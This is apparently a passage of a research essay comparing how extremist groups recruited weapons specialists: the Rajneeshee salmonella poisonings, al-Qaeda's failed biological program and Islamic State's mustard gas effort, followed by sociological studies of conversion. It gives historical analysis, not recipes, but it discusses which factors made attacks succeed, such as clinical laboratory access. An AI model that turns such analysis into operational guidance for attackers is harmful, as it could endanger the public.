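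Aum's weapons programs gained very little from its burglaries, and no known Aum weapon came from the NEC or Mitsubishi data. Inoue's members kept written records of their contacts and targets, which the police found when they arrested the people carrying them. A list of hundreds of soldiers or dozens of employees endangers everyone on it, including those who have done nothing wrong.

The soldiers' training was also of limited use. Aum never fought the armed uprising it was preparing for, and it attacked the subway with five men carrying bags. The warning of the raid could have mattered more than everything else the insiders provided, though it required no special skill and perhaps only a telephone call.

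After the attack, Aum's followers also gained access to ministries' computers through software work, without the group having to convert any civil servants. Software firms linked to Aum had developed systems for government ministries and major companies, according to Kyodo News' *AUM voluntarily reports to agency about software firms* (2000). Aum told the Public Security Investigation Agency about eight of these firms and said that it had instructed its followers to work only for private companies in future. Having built the systems does not mean that they misused them.

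## The Rajneeshee poisonings in Oregon in 1984

In September and October 1984, followers of the Indian mystic Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The attack made 751 people ill. Forty-five of them went to hospital, and nobody died. The medical specialist behind the attack was a nurse. Six years later, Aum put a virologist in charge of its biological program, which as far as anyone knows made no one ill.

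### Winning a county election

Rajneesh had built a large following in Poona, India, before he moved to America in 1981. That July his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, bought a 64,000-acre ranch in central Oregon, according to the Oregon History Project. About 4,000 disciples eventually lived in the commune there, Rajneeshpuram, according to the federal appeals judge William Canby's opinion in *United States v. Croft* (1997), a ruling on two of the commune's leaders.

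The commune's leaders quarreled with their neighbors over land and began using elections to settle these disputes. In April 1982 Sheela told about 60 disciples to move to the village of Antelope and take over its council. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, the leaders set out to control the Wasco County Court, the county's governing body, after opponents blocked the incorporation of Rajneeshpuram in late 1983. They planned to bus in thousands of homeless people from across the country as new voters and to make other residents too sick to vote.

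The first victims were two county commissioners, who drank contaminated water while touring the ranch on 29 August 1984. One of them, Bill Hulse, spent four days in hospital, and doctors told him he would have died without treatment, according to The Oregonian's *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles' with poison, homeless* (2011). The plotters next considered the town's water supply, but could not work out how to poison it, so they turned to restaurants. The restaurant poisonings seem to have been a rehearsal for a main attack in the days before the election, which the plotters never carried out.

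Neither part of the plan won them any seats. Officials tightened the checks on new voters, and the commune boycotted the election once it was clear the homeless people would not be able to vote. Many residents of The Dalles already suspected the Rajneeshees and turned out in large numbers to vote against them.

### The people Sheela trusted

Probably no more than a dozen leaders fully understood the poisoning plot, according to a blog post by Oxford University Press (2009). Sheela ran the commune from day to day and passed on Rajneesh's orders. He had stopped speaking in public, so most disciples knew what he wanted only through her. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse practitioner born in the Philippines as Diane Onang, ran the Rajneesh Medical Corporation.

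Ava Avalos, a disciple in her mid-twenties, later described to a federal court how she joined the group around Sheela. The transcript is in Epstein Exposed's *Criminal trial testimony* (2011), on a website for documents from an unrelated case. Avalos grew up in San Diego, where her parents sent her to Catholic schools. She took up yoga at 15, in a meditation center with pictures of Rajneesh on the walls, and felt that he answered questions the Church had never answered. At 19 she took a break from her studies at Berkeley to see him in India.

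She moved to the ranch in late 1982 and joined a team that answered Rajneesh's mail. Disciples wrote to him for spiritual advice, and the typists replied with a few lines of their own and a quotation from his books. Then she volunteered to work at the commune's disco in Portland, where Sheela liked her margaritas and asked her for a card reading. Within months she was managing the commune's hotel in the city. When a bomb exploded there in July 1983, she handled the evacuation so well that Rajneesh sent her a watch.

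Soon afterwards Sheela put Avalos on a list of 24 people who she thought would protect Rajneesh with their lives. They learned to use guns and guarded his house in shifts, on top of their ordinary jobs. Avalos said that by the summer of 1985 she was sometimes sleeping four hours a night. In 1984 she went to work at the medical center, under Puja.

Like Aum's leaders, Sheela picked people for loyalty, and in this case also for staying calm. Avalos needed no scientific training for her next task. According to The Oregonian, a driver who knew nothing of the plot took her from restaurant to restaurant and waited while she went briefly into each.

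Avalos told the court she had come to see how desperately she had wanted a family and a group to belong to. She was speaking ten years later with complete immunity from prosecution, so she could speak frankly, but she also had reason to present herself as someone others had led astray. Her account of her steady promotion is probably more reliable, since colleagues could have contradicted it.

### Who refused, and what Rajneesh knew

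At least one disciple seems to have had no warning of what Puja planned when he went to lunch with her. She was wearing a wig. He helped himself to the salad bar, then watched in horror as she contaminated it and went back to finish her meal. Investigators learned of this only after the commune had collapsed.

There is better evidence about who refused to take part in a later plot. In May 1985 Sheela proposed killing several of the commune's enemies, including Charles Turner, the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon. Federal authorities were investigating sham marriages that had brought foreign disciples into the country. At one meeting Susan Hagan, who ran the commune's construction and security, said she would lead the discussion so that everyone would know Sheela was not forcing them. Asahara also made his disciples share in decisions about crimes.

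But several of Sheela's followers objected, unlike the disciples whom Asahara consulted after the death in training. Avalos named at least four, including Sheela's husband. One woman said that she could not kill anybody but still supported Sheela. Sheela sent two of the objectors out of the room, and a few days later she came back with a tape of Rajneesh to persuade the doubters.

Avalos said it was hard to make out the words, so a disciple transcribed them. She remembered Rajneesh saying that killing people might be necessary for them to stay in Oregon, and that Hitler had been a man of great vision. Other disciples gave reasons to distrust such tapes. Satya Bharti Franklin, who had helped edit the commune's recordings, wrote that Sheela had them cut to convey what she wanted. Sheela's husband recalled in 2020 that she would ask Rajneesh a broad question and treat his answer as approval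 for a particular plan.

The evidence that Rajneesh knew about the restaurant poisonings is weaker still. David Knapp, the commune's mayor, told the FBI that Sheela claimed to have discussed the plan with Rajneesh. By her account, he said it was best not to hurt people, but they should not worry if a few died. The Oregonian states that Rajneesh pushed for even more extreme acts than poisoning the commissioners, but this claim also relies on what Sheela told her inner circle. At a bail hearing after Rajneesh's arrest in late October 1985, a federal prosecutor said he could not link Rajneesh to the murder plots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Plots on Guru's Behalf Alleged*. Rajneesh pleaded guilty to immigration offenses and had to leave the country, but prosecutors never charged him over the poisonings.

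Rajneesh may well have known more than anyone proved, but the people Sheela recruited only needed to believe that he approved. Few disciples could ask him, so Sheela could use his authority with or without his permission. Asahara, by contrast, gave many of his orders in person, and several of the men who received them later testified about it.

### Why a nurse succeeded where Aum's scientists failed

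Sheela's group set itself a much easier task than Aum, which wanted a catastrophe. The group needed to keep people at home for a few days, and an ordinary stomach illness could do that. Oxford University Press argues that the Oregon case was less a form of bioterrorism than a criminal attempt to manipulate an election. This understates the seriousness of infecting hundreds of strangers, including small children, but the narrow aim helps explain the result. The plotters were also lucky that nobody died, as Hulse's illness shows.

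Puja's training suited this task because clinical laboratories deal with Salmonella routinely. Endo had far more research experience, but in the wrong field. Sheela happened to have a trusted follower whose ordinary skills were enough for what she wanted.

The clinic may have mattered as much as Puja's skills. The Rajneesh Medical Corporation treated real patients and had a legitimate reason to run a laboratory, whereas Aum later avoided the usual suppliers for fear of the police. Jim Weaver, an Oregon congressman at the time of the attack, told the History News Network after September 2001 that people had only just recognized how much access "the identity of a medical corporation" could give. Because the Rajneeshees had set up their own institution, they did not have to persuade an employee of another one to help them.

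The clinic also made secrecy easier inside the commune, because an assistant in a working laboratory would have had little reason to ask what the bacteria were for. At most four people seem to have worked on the bacteria, and some of them may not have known the purpose.

The commune had better-qualified medical staff than Puja. Rajneesh's physician of record testified about salmonella cultures and Puja's activities, according to a summary of grand jury witnesses in Epstein Exposed's *Grand jury testimony* (2011). Another disciple, who knew about herbs, said Puja had asked her for one that would make someone sick. A third said Puja had told her she carried the AIDS virus, and that she had lived in isolation until she learned this was false.

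At least one doctor helped Sheela's group, though no known evidence links that doctor to the restaurant attacks. When members suspected a homeless man of planning to kidnap Rajneesh, they took him to the clinic, supposedly for a tuberculosis test. Puja put him to sleep, and the doctor gave him a so-called truth serum. Sheela and others then questioned him for hours and learned little of use. Ikuo Hayashi later did much the same to members of Aum.

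Even with a legitimate clinic, the group gave up on its plan to contaminate the water supply. If it had wanted to kill thousands of people, it would probably have faced many of the same difficulties as Aum. Investigators eventually searched the clinic's laboratory and found bacteria that matched those from the victims.

The limited aim was probably the most important advantage, because it meant that modest skills and ordinary medical access were enough. However, one successful attack is too little evidence to establish how much each advantage contributed.

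### The year before anyone could prove it

Epidemiologists first looked for an accidental cause. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), published in the medical journal JAMA, describes how they compared restaurant customers and employees who had fallen ill with others who had not. People who had eaten from salad bars were much more likely to be sick. The usual explanation for such an outbreak would have been a shared supplier, food or water source, but the investigators found none that all the affected restaurants had in common.

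Many restaurant workers had fallen ill before most of the customers, and a state health official blamed the workers' poor hygiene. That explanation would have required workers at several unconnected restaurants to become careless at about the same time. The JAMA study later found no evidence that sick employees had started the outbreak, although they may have helped spread it.

Still, deliberate poisoning would have seemed a strange explanation in 1984. Salmonella outbreaks are common, and nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand. The plotters wanted to make voters sick, and publicity would have ruined the plan.

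Local people suspected the Rajneeshees from the start, but outsiders could attribute this to prejudice against an unpopular religion. One resident recalled in a local newspaper, held by the University of Oregon Libraries (2018), that people elsewhere had found it easy to call residents paranoid. Weaver thought many officials were also afraid of causing a panic.

On 28 February 1985 Weaver gave a speech in Congress that indirectly accused the commune and mentioned its well-equipped medical laboratory. According to The New Republic, Knapp responded by threatening that fifteen Oregonians would die for every Rajneeshee killed in an attack on the group. In April Weaver received a letter demanding an apology, written on the stationery of the commune's medical association. He was right about the poisonings, but his case was circumstantial, and investigators still had no witness from inside the commune.

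The Rajneeshee leaders fell out. Avalos remembered Sheela saying that she was unhappy at the ranch and no longer willing to go to prison for Rajneesh. Sheela and several other leaders left suddenly on 14 September 1985, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Two days later Rajneesh began publicly accusing them of a series of crimes, including attempted murder, and invited the authorities to investigate. He had an obvious interest in blaming Sheela, and outsiders were skeptical at first. But his invitation helped bring some 50 investigators to the ranch on 2 October, and they found bacteria matching those from the poisonings.

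The people who had served under Sheela then had to decide whom to protect. According to the police log of The Dalles Task Force (1985), detectives began interviewing Knapp on 29 October, in sessions scheduled from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. Avalos went before the state grand jury in November. Of the 72 people listed in the summary of its witnesses, 23 said nothing of substance, mostly because they asked for a lawyer, but investigators needed only a few well-placed people to talk.

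In July 1986, Sheela and Puja accepted convictions for the poisonings. Puja received four and a half years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges*, and left prison after 39 months, according to Deseret News' *Guru's Ex-Aide Returns*. Sheela served about two and a half years for a long list of crimes. Hagan and the commune's finance chief, Sally-Anne Croft, did not go on trial for the plot to murder Turner until 1995. All five government witnesses had been involved in the plot and had made deals with prosecutors. Kazuaki Okazaki, by contrast, took money from Asahara to stay silent when he left Aum in 1990.

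## How al-Qaeda and Islamic State sought weapons specialists

Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist network, tried and failed to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan before American-led forces drove it out in late 2001. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and was using sulfur mustard (mustard gas) by July 2015. Al-Qaeda had to find specialists who would help a secret network, whereas Islamic State took over a university's laboratories and kept on some of the government's employees.

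### Al-Qaeda's volunteers and hired help

*A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes four people with scientific training who worked for or advised al-Qaeda's biological program. The network gave the laboratory work to a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree from an American college, who had tested blood and urine as a medical technician in his country's army. Leitenberg considers him unqualified and writes that he achieved nothing. His experience was fairly similar to that of Puja, the nurse behind the Oregon poisonings, but she needed only to cause a common stomach illness, while al-Qaeda wanted anthrax.

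Al-Qaeda also paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment in Europe and obtain dangerous bacteria. He was the only one of the four with the right training, but he also failed. Sellers may have turned him away, or he may have taken the money and not tried very hard. Al-Qaeda would have had trouble telling which, because it had no better microbiologist to check his account.

The other two were retired Pakistani nuclear scientists who offered their services and advised Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy. Their offer suggests that they sympathized with the cause, though they may also have wanted money or importance. As far as Leitenberg could tell, their advice did not help the biological work, which was far from their field. Aum had similarly put a physicist in charge of growing bacteria because he was educated and the group trusted him.

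Leitenberg has argued since at least 2004 that American officials exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism, so he may be inclined to judge these efforts harshly. But he drew on declassified documents for his account, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

A secret network has to take whatever help it can get, because it cannot advertise and any stranger it approaches might be an informer. Veterans of state weapons programs would have been the most useful recruits, but Leitenberg knows of no biological weapons scientist from the Soviet, Iraqi or South African programs who went to work for terrorists.

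Some specialists already had access to a weapon. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and news organizations. Leitenberg attributes the letters to a highly trained researcher at a leading American biodefense laboratory, although the suspect died before a court could test the case. Leonid Rink, one of the few Soviet chemists who made advanced nerve agents, passed a vial of one to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman. Rink presumably did this for money, in which case the gang was buying a finished poison, whereas al-Qaeda was paying a man to look for one.

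### Iraqi chemists before the fall of Mosul

From late 2003 the al-Abud network, an insurgent group in Iraq that included former members of Saddam Hussein's security services, recruited an older Iraqi chemist and then a younger one. Sympathetic businessmen bought their supplies. According to Leitenberg, both chemists were incompetent, and neither made the weapons the network had asked for. Specialists should have been easier to find in Iraq, because Saddam's government had run a large chemical weapons program in the 1980s. American inspectors had broken up the network by June 2004. In their report, they warned of the "maturity" of its production, a description Leitenberg calls false.

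In 2005, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq gained a better-qualified recruit, Salih al-Sabawi, known as Abu Malik. He had worked at Muthanna, Saddam's main chemical weapons plant, according to The Daily Beast's *ISIS Chemical Weapon Specialist Was ‘Gathering Equipment’ Before He Was Killed*. Engineers are unusually common among Islamist militants, but few had his background. In the summer of 2014 he reportedly met Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and became the group's chief chemical weapons engineer, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Salih al-Sabawi*. An American airstrike killed him on 24 January 2015.

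Nobody is known to have interviewed Abu Malik about his motives. He joined an insurgency two years after his old employer fell and was still with the insurgency's successor nine years later, which suggests commitment. He may have cared more about fighting the Americans than about religion. The United States and its allies had promised tens of millions of dollars to find peaceful work for Iraq's weapons specialists, but the money took five years to arrive. The Daily Beast doubts that it would have made a difference to Abu Malik, who went underground soon after the invasion.

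American officials disagreed about how much he mattered. One told The Daily Beast that he "wasn't some enlisted guy," while others called him a mid-level fighter. Leitenberg notes that the American and United Nations inspectors who had searched Iraq for weapons did not know of him. In *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, Strack (2017) thinks that people sometimes overstate what Saddam's former staff contributed. None of those the American-led coalition reportedly killed or captured was a confirmed senior member of Saddam's weapons program.

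The Counter Extremism Project credits Abu Malik with producing mustard gas within six months of joining Islamic State. However, a defense official said just after his death that there was no evidence he had acquired chemical weapons, and the first known mustard attack came six months after he died. Abu Malik may have begun work that others finished. It may also have suited officials to describe him as irreplaceable after they had killed him.

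### A government job in Mosul

Suleiman al-Afari, a geologist at Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Minerals, told a reporter that he started working on chemical weapons because he wanted to keep his job. When Islamic State took Mosul, his salary from Baghdad stopped, but he went to his office anyway, according to Field (2019) in *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons*. Government jobs, he explained, "are hard to get." Eventually the group's administrators came to the office and gave him a new assignment.

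He helped organize laboratories at Mosul University and workshops around the city, and built up the program's supplies. This was close to the ordinary work a ministry official might do. Islamic State did not need him to have religious visions or cut himself off from his family. American forces captured him in February 2016 while he was on his way to visit his sick mother.

Al-Afari gave the interview to The Washington Post while on death row in a prison in Iraqi Kurdistan. "They didn't force anyone," he said, according to Fox News' *Iraq scientist on death row claims he successfully helped ISIS*. A condemned man would gain more by saying he was threatened, so this part of his account is fairly believable. But he also had a reason to present himself as a civil servant rather than a believer. He also played down the weapons, saying he did not think they were ever very dangerous.

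His background is also in doubt. In March 2016, The Christian Science Monitor's *What is the ISIS top chemical weapons engineer telling the US?* described him as a chemical and biological weapons expert from Saddam's time. He may have been both a weapons expert and a geologist, or officials may have exaggerated their prisoner's importance, as they may have done with Abu Malik.

Whatever his background, al-Afari gave American interrogators names and locations during about a month of questioning, and these led directly to airstrikes, according to Strack. An employee with no attachment to the cause has little reason to stay silent, but some of Aum's believers also confessed after their arrest.

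### Adverts, payrolls and foreign recruits

UNITAD, the United Nations team that collected evidence of Islamic State's crimes in Iraq, opened its inquiry into chemical and biological weapons in 2020. It obtained internal records showing that the group had planned to use Mosul University as a research center. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* reports that scientific experts working for Islamic State used the laboratories, equipment and stores the group had seized there.

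Islamic State then recruited more or less openly. It placed job adverts for scientists and technical experts, including some abroad, and drew people from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Its payroll records listed more than 1,000 fighters in weapons production of all kinds, and hundreds of people worked on chemical weapons. Its weapons production committee had a budget of over $1 million a month. Aum could easily have afforded that budget, but it could hardly have advertised for nerve agent chemists as Islamic State advertised for scientists.

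Most of the hundreds were probably not scientists, just as most of the 300 people in Aum's science ministry were not. The head of UNITAD told the Security Council in December 2021 that "small teams" of qualified experts, some from abroad, had improved the program. *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (Global Issues, 2021) reproduces his account, in which the weapons became more varied and sophisticated after new experts arrived.

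Leitenberg is much more skeptical, calling the reports of scientists joining the group "muddled or spurious". He thought a single French national had apparently been responsible for the mustard gas. He wrote this two years before UNITAD began to examine the group's records, which are better evidence of how many people it employed. The records do not rule out his suggestion that one person did the hardest part, as Masami Tsuchiya did for Aum.

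At least one of the recruits seems to have been a believer. A prisoner in Baghdad identified only as Ahmed, who was 36 and had a doctorate in medicinal chemistry, was still proud of his work when he spoke to The Daily Beast for *ISIS Chemical-Weapons Expert Speaks*. He said Islamic State had been looking for scientists, and according to the article he had wanted a chance to use his knowledge. The Senate staff told a similar story about Tsuchiya, who supposedly joined Aum for its laboratories, but it fits Ahmed better because Islamic State really was hiring chemists. His pride could have come from his faith, the work itself, or both.

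### Attacks and casualties

On 8 March 2016, Islamic State fired rockets containing sulfur mustard at Taza Khurmatu, a mostly Shia Turkmen town in northern Iraq. Two children died, and thousands of residents sought medical treatment. According to UN News, Baghdadi personally ordered the attack and wanted as many casualties as possible. He also approved bonuses for soldiers who used chemical weapons.

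According to the Arms Control Association, UN investigators found that two of the poisons the group tested had also killed prisoners in its experiments. Leitenberg's statement that no deaths were reported from the group's chemical attacks is wrong about Taza Khurmatu and leaves out these prisoners.

The number of attacks is less certain. UNITAD thinks that Islamic State may have carried out at least 12 others in Iraq, and its team leader mentioned 35 unconfirmed reports. Strack used local news and social media to count 76 attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, but warns that nobody has independently verified many of them. Leitenberg suspects that the total is too high, because the Syrian government and Islamic State had reasons to exaggerate.

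The UN's figure is probably not a second, independent count. The 76 incidents include 48 in Iraq, and the UN's numbers also total 48 if one adds Taza Khurmatu, the 12 other attacks and the 35 unconfirmed reports. The match could be a coincidence, but the UN's team leader also described the program in words very close to Strack's, so her team had probably consulted his work.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, found reasonable grounds to conclude that Islamic State had attacked the Syrian town of Marea with sulfur mustard on 1 September 2015, according to MP-IDSA's *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria’s Marea*.

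Islamic State had usable chemical weapons, but they killed few people compared with its guns and bombs. Strack thinks their main effect was to frighten and delay enemy troops. Al-Afari also remembered that the group wanted a weapon that could "terrify." The UN investigators suspected that it had also considered nerve agents, but Strack found no public evidence that it ever made one. Aum killed about twenty people in Matsumoto and Tokyo with a nerve agent that came from the laboratory of one convert, the chemist Tsuchiya. The attacks took place in such different settings that their death tolls are a poor measure of skill, but Tsuchiya made a more lethal weapon than Islamic State's much larger staff did.

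### What the courts have established

UNITAD gave a confidential report on the chemical weapons to Iraq's Supreme Judicial Council in October 2023. It had identified 21 suspects, including foreigners. Some were probably dead, and others were in detention or living in third countries. UNITAD's head said that courts had rarely, if ever, tried a non-state group's use of chemical weapons. He seems to have overlooked Japan's trials of Aum members, although the courts there convicted them of murder rather than of using a banned weapon.

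In early 2026 the American military moved 5,704 detainees from Syrian prisons to Iraq, where investigators finished questioning them by September, according to Rudaw's *Iraq completes interrogations for 5704 alleged terrorists from 67 nationalities*. Iraq's judiciary said that six of them had taken part in enslaving Yazidis, a religious minority. Rudaw's report mentions no suspects in the chemical weapons program.

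On 30 November 2026 a court in Baghdad sentenced seven French nationals to life in prison and three others to 15 years for affiliation with Islamic State. This brought the number of French nationals convicted in the case to 45, according to Xinhua's *Iraqi court sentences 7 French nationals to life over IS membership* (2026). The announcement does not connect any of them with the Frenchman who Leitenberg believes made the mustard gas.

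These trials may never reveal much about why specialists joined. Iraqi law allows the death penalty for belonging to a terrorist organization, so a court can sentence a chemist to death without establishing what he made or whether he believed in the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* (2026) warned in October that the detainees faced unfair trials followed by execution. Human Rights Watch had already alleged that some earlier convictions relied on confessions obtained under torture, which would be very weak evidence of motive. Researchers questioned Tsuchiya eleven times before Japan executed him, but only a few short press interviews exist with Islamic State's specialists.

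### Belief, money, fear and the wish to keep a job

Al-Afari is the clearest case of a man who worked for Islamic State to keep his job. He helped its chemists by organizing the places and supplies they needed. His case suggests that a group can fill many of the posts around its scientists with people who just want a salary. It does not show that a reluctant employee would have done the chemistry equally well, because he was an administrator.

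Abu Malik, Ahmed and many of the foreigners, who had to travel to a war zone to take up their posts, probably joined out of belief. Together they produced usable weapons, though nobody outside the program can say who did what. But belief did not make up for poor qualifications. The Malaysian who ran al-Qaeda's laboratory was presumably loyal, yet achieved nothing.

Paying specialists has not worked well on its own. Al-Qaeda paid a microbiologist who came back without what it wanted, and bin Laden could not supervise him while he traveled in Europe. Money probably helped Islamic State, but its paid staff worked in its own laboratories under its own managers, and it could stop the salary of anyone who did nothing.

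Fear is the hardest of the four to assess. No specialist is known to have said that he worked on these weapons under a direct threat, and al-Afari denied that anyone did. The fear he described was of unemployment. Yet he lived under a group that beheaded and burned its prisoners, so he may have known without being threatened that refusing could be dangerous. In Aum, fear kept at least one sarin worker at her post after she had lost her faith, so frightened people can do usable work. But a frightened expert can also work slowly or hide a mistake, and a guard without scientific training may not notice.

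### What holding a city changed

Comparing Islamic State with its predecessors shows what territory contributes better than comparing it with Aum, because the first two were largely the same organization. Abu Malik belonged to al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2005. In the years that followed, the group's members were the main suspects in a series of chlorine bombings, which killed no more people than ordinary explosives would have. In June 2013 Iraqi forces caught a cell of five men with three makeshift laboratories. A year later the group held Mosul, and about a year after that it was firing mustard gas.

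Strack attributes the change to secure territory, the laboratories in Mosul and easier access to supplies. New specialists arrived in the same period, so territory alone does not explain the change. But they came largely because there was now a state of sorts to join, with salaries and a university.

In *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis comparing Islamic State with Aum, Lucey (2021) similarly found that a chemical weapons effort becomes more likely when a group has a safe haven or can change its technical approach. Safe haven alone does not separate the two groups, because Aum had its own buildings, plenty of money and several years of lax policing. But Aum had to convert its specialists first, with no guarantee that they would include a bacteriologist, while Islamic State could assign work to the staff of institutions it had taken over, such as ministries.

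Holding a city also exposed the program to attack. The group hid laboratories in residential neighborhoods to avoid airstrikes, but strikes still killed specialists and destroyed workshops. By early 2016, according to Field, al-Afari was visiting a car repair shop where poorly trained staff were making the weapons with inadequate equipment. Aum's specialists worked under much less pressure because the Japanese police did not know about their work.

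After Islamic State lost Mosul in mid-2017, its recorded chemical attacks stopped. Strack thinks the experts had probably already escaped to Syria, so the group still had people who knew how to make the weapons. It also had strong reason to use them, because it was fighting for its survival. American intelligence believed it was forming a new chemical weapons cell, but no attack had followed by October 2017, when Strack was writing. Three or four months is a short time to judge by, and the group had by then found it could frighten troops more cheaply with small drones.

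The group also tried to pass its knowledge to followers abroad. In July 2017 Australian police stopped two brothers in Sydney who were planning to release a poisonous gas. A controller in Syria had sent them instructions. Strack writes that they had obtained some of what they needed but were far from having a working device.

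## What research says about who converts

About nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's recruiting workshops in the late 1970s did not join. Members believed that the Church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah, and many outsiders believed that it brainwashed recruits. Two researchers counted both the people who joined and those who went home. Nobody seems to have done this for Aum, the Rajneeshees or Islamic State, so the Church offers better evidence than they do of how often this kind of persuasion works.

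### Counting the people who refused

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Barker (2011) recalls that a member of the Unification Church, a Cambridge history graduate, asked her to study it because he worried that another sociologist was about to give a paper based only on press reports and the word of a disaffected former member. She needed about two years to get access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she also lived in the Church's centers for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists questionnaires from 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

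She then followed more than a thousand people who signed up for live-in workshops in and around London during 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* reported that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

Even these figures overstate how easy recruitment was, because everyone at a workshop had already agreed to spend time with the Church. Members also approached strangers in the street, most of whom presumably did not stop.

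High turnover kept the Church small. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, the head of an anti-cult group complained that he knew of hundreds who had joined. She replied that hundreds might well have joined, but many had left. She later found that most of the first children to grow up in the movement had left it too.

Galanter (1980) describes a similar study in the United States in *Psychological induction into the large-group*. He gave psychological tests to people at different points in a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71 percent left. Those who stayed already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. In the end, 9 percent joined.

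In Galanter's study, the people who joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they did not believe more strongly or feel closer to the group. This suggests that someone can accept a group's teachings and still return to his friends outside it. However, Galanter studied only 104 people and was comparing about nine joiners with about twenty late dropouts, so a few unusual cases could have produced the difference. Among Aum's converts, the pattern of weak outside ties fits Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist with few friends, better than Hideo Murai, who had a wife and a job at Kobe Steel.

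The two studies took place in different countries but agree closely on how many people joined. Both measured the effect of a short, intensive program on volunteers. Asahara spent years with his senior disciples, and a persuader with that much time might have converted more people. But a long relationship also gives people more time to leave, and most of the British converts left.

### Friends before doctrine

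In the early 1960s the Unification Church in America was a tiny West Coast group that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark observed the group for about a year and a half. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) presents their model of conversion, which they based on the group's first 21 converts. They had full information on 15 of them.

In their model, a person must first feel serious and lasting tension, and must be used to looking to religion for answers. He becomes a seeker because the ordinary churches have disappointed him. He then has to meet the group at a turning point in his life, such as failing a degree or moving to a new town, and grow fond of at least one member. His ties to people outside the group must be weak or weaken. These six conditions can produce someone who sincerely says he believes. To become a convert who gives the group his time and money,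 he also needs intensive daily contact with other members. Each condition excludes some people, so only a handful meet all seven.

The tension usually came from frustrated ambition. One convert saw himself as a young Thomas Edison but had failed at two colleges and worked in a plywood factory. Another had just gone bankrupt after trying to turn a house into student lodgings. The missionary who brought the faith to America had believed since her teens that God had a special mission for her. The group told such people that they would rule the restored Earth and that early converts would get the best positions. Lofland and Stark concede that many people live with worse frustrations and never join anything.

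Friendship explains more about who joined. The sociologists described conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." A housewife became close to the missionary, and two of her neighbors followed her. One neighbor's husband came next, and then his friend from work. Most grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre.

The most intellectual convert was a linguistics student with a prestigious fellowship. For some weeks after he turned his life over to the missionary, he admitted that he had not entirely reconciled her teachings with his intellect. He said that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to fill the gaps in his understanding. His education helped him find objections, but by then he was strongly attached to her and wanted the objections to have answers.

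Later researchers kept the part of the model about personal ties and doubted most of the rest. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chanted for happiness and material benefits. Snow took part as a nominal convert for a year and a half. They also drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, and 330 of these had enough detail for most of their tests.

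Friends or relatives had recruited 82 percent of these Nichiren Shoshu members. Only 22 percent had been religious seekers, although under the model all of them should have been. They also did not need to cut themselves off from other people. The group did not ask them to live in communes, so they could keep their homes and jobs.

The 82 percent figure describes how the movement reached the people who joined, and leaves out the friends and relatives who said no. Members may have invited ten people for every one who joined, or a hundred. Newspaper testimonies also come mostly from keen members, since few editors of a movement's paper would print the story of someone who lost interest and quit.

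Snow and Phillips raise a more serious difficulty with nearly everything known about why people convert. Converts reinterpret their pasts after they join. One young man said that he had thought he was "pretty cool" before joining, and realized only after chanting for a while that he had been a total loser. The movement had taught him to see his old life as a problem that it then solved. If a researcher had met him a year earlier, he would have reported no tension.

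Aum's converts may have reinterpreted their pasts after joining. Kenichi Hirose described his search for the meaning of life about twenty years after it began, and Tsuchiya recalled his childhood feelings of déjà vu after years of religious training. Both men may have remembered correctly, but by then they had learned to describe their lives as a spiritual search. Their actions, such as Hirose's decision to turn down a job at NEC, are safer evidence than their later accounts of what they had felt.

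Four years after this test, Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of groups ranging from the Mormons to a UFO cult. Only two of the seven conditions seemed indispensable, bonds of affection with members and intensive contact with them. The rest held only in some groups. Greil and Rudy recommended that sociologists stop looking for one sequence of steps that fits every convert, partly because people in the same group often joined for different reasons.

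However, their two conditions are hard to test because almost anyone who becomes an active member of a group spends a lot of time with its members and comes to like some of them. A study that looks only at converts will therefore nearly always find both conditions, whether or not they caused the conversion. Galanter's late dropouts felt as close to the group as the joiners did but still left, so closeness was not enough to keep them, though it may still be necessary.

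### The dispute over brainwashing

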